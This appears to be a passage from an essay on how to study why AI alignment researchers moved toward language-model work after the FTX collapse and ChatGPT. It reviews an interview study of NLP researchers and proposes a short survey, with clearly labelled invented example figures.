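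Observers' explanations are no more reliable than researchers' own. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that the turn towards control had continued. Two readers disagreed in the comments about why, and each suggested a motive that suited their own opinion of control. One thought that researchers had given up on giving AI good values, while the other saw control as an extra margin of safety that would also buy time for alignment research.

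People also confuse separate events when they look back. Someone asked in 2026 about the effect of ChatGPT has used many better models since its release, and may attribute GPT-4's abilities to the first version. Asking earlier helps only if the question covers the right period. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, researchers at Constellation, a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area, describe what had changed since September 2023. Their memories were fresh, but by September 2023 FTX had been bankrupt for ten months and ChatGPT was already widely used.

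### A model from natural language processing

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch et al., 2023) comes closest to the interviews that alignment would need. The team interviewed 26 NLP researchers about how their field had changed during their careers. They chose people who varied in seniority, location and research area, and asked each to suggest others. About 69 percent of participants worked in universities and the rest in industry. Interviews averaged 58 minutes, and the team began by asking each person to compare the field today with the field when they started.

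To reduce the influence of the interviewer's impressions, a team member who had not been present labelled each interview by theme, using a list the team had agreed on and kept revising. The team also compared participants' accounts with counts from the field's published papers. Participants complained, for instance, that everyone used the same few models. The counts supported this complaint, since 46.7 percent of papers in the main NLP archive in 2021 cited BERT, a Google language model.

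The participants described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply an important new method to every task they can find, then turn to its flaws or look for something new once the easy results run out. This suggests another explanation for the growth in language-model work after 2022. Some alignment researchers may have moved simply because a new tool made publishable results easy to get.

Several participants also thought that free, well-made software acts like funding, because it makes projects that use it more affordable and projects that need their own tools relatively more expensive. A cheap chat model would have had the same effect on alignment research. A researcher who started using one might truthfully say that money had influenced her choice, even though she had neither lost nor gained a grant.

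The effects of money and ideas were hard to separate even when participants looked back over decades. Around the turn of the century, NLP researchers began to judge work by scores on shared tests, known as benchmarks. Some participants attributed this to new methods from statistics, and others to the field having grown too large to run on personal acquaintance. One credited much of the change to Anthony Tether, who became head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2001 and demanded measurable results every year. But Gururaja and colleagues also point to a published tribute that discusses a change in the agency's priorities in the mid-1980s. The two changes may have been separate, but an interviewer who relied on one person's memory could still have dated DARPA's influence about fifteen years too late.

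Status may have affected the interview answers. Many participants said that others in the field valued making models larger, but few said they valued it much themselves. They may have been an unusual group, or people may be more willing to report an unfashionable motive in others than in themselves. If the second explanation is right, a survey of alignment researchers should also ask about their colleagues' motives.

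The interviews happened to run from November 2022 to May 2023, and participants often brought up ChatGPT and GPT-4. This let Gururaja and colleagues record reactions as they happened, though the releases probably also affected which parts of the past seemed important to participants. The sample's most important weakness here is that it consists of people who had succeeded and stayed, as Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in it had at least three publications.

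### A short survey

Six questions would cover most of what testimony can add.

| Question | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What were you working on in October 2022, and how much of next year's income did you expect from FTX? | Starting agenda and exposure | Whether you were already losing interest |
| When did you first consider changing, and do you have a dated record of it? | Whether the change began before either event | The reason |
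| What would you have worked on in October 2023 if your grant had continued? | Your view of what the lost money changed | Whether you would really have stayed |
| What if you had lost the grant, but no new language models had come out? | Your view of what the collapse did on its own | How you would have read the older evidence |
| What if neither had happened? | Your view of the earlier trend | Other events that would have changed your plans |
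| Which grants and jobs did you turn down, and which applications failed? | The options you actually had | Options you never looked for |

The three hypothetical questions ask respondents to imagine the cases that history did not provide, including a 2023 without ChatGPT. Suppose that a survey reaches FTX-funded theorists, and that their answers give these invented shares for prosaic work in October 2023:

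```
both events (what happened)        60%
ChatGPT only, grant continued      45%
collapse only, no new models       25%
neither event                      15%
```

The trend is then 15 points. The collapse alone adds 10 points, new language models alone add 30, and the interaction adds the remaining 5. No other design for this period yields all four numbers so directly, but three of the four percentages describe situations that researchers had to imagine.

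Answers given to sound respectable would overstate the effect of new models alone and understate the interaction. If 10 of every 100 respondents would have stayed in theory with a grant, but claim that the evidence would have moved them anyway, the true figure in the second row would be 35 percent instead of 45. New models alone would then add 20 points, and the interaction would be 15 points, two-thirds of it hidden by the flattering answers.

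The survey could ask half the respondents about money first and half about ChatGPT first. If the order changes the answers, people are partly making up their reasons on the spot. But with 20 people in each half, only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points would show up reliably. The survey could also ask for the dated record before any reasons, which would make it harder for respondents to fit the chronology to their explanation. Respondents should be able to name causes that are neither money nor evidence, such as failed experiments, a new child or a supervisor who left.

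Anonymity matters more than usual because some respondents will be applying to the funders who read the results. It would have to cover small details as well as names, since in a field this size "a mathematician who lost a three-year grant" may identify one person.

People who do not answer the survey could change the result. If 60 researchers had depended on FTX, 40 replied, and 10 of those 40 would have kept their topic if the funding had continued, the survey result would be 25 percent. The true share could be anywhere from 17 to 50 percent, depending on the other 20. Former researchers are the most likely to ignore a survey about alignment, so finding five of them could be more useful than getting another fifty replies from people still in the field.
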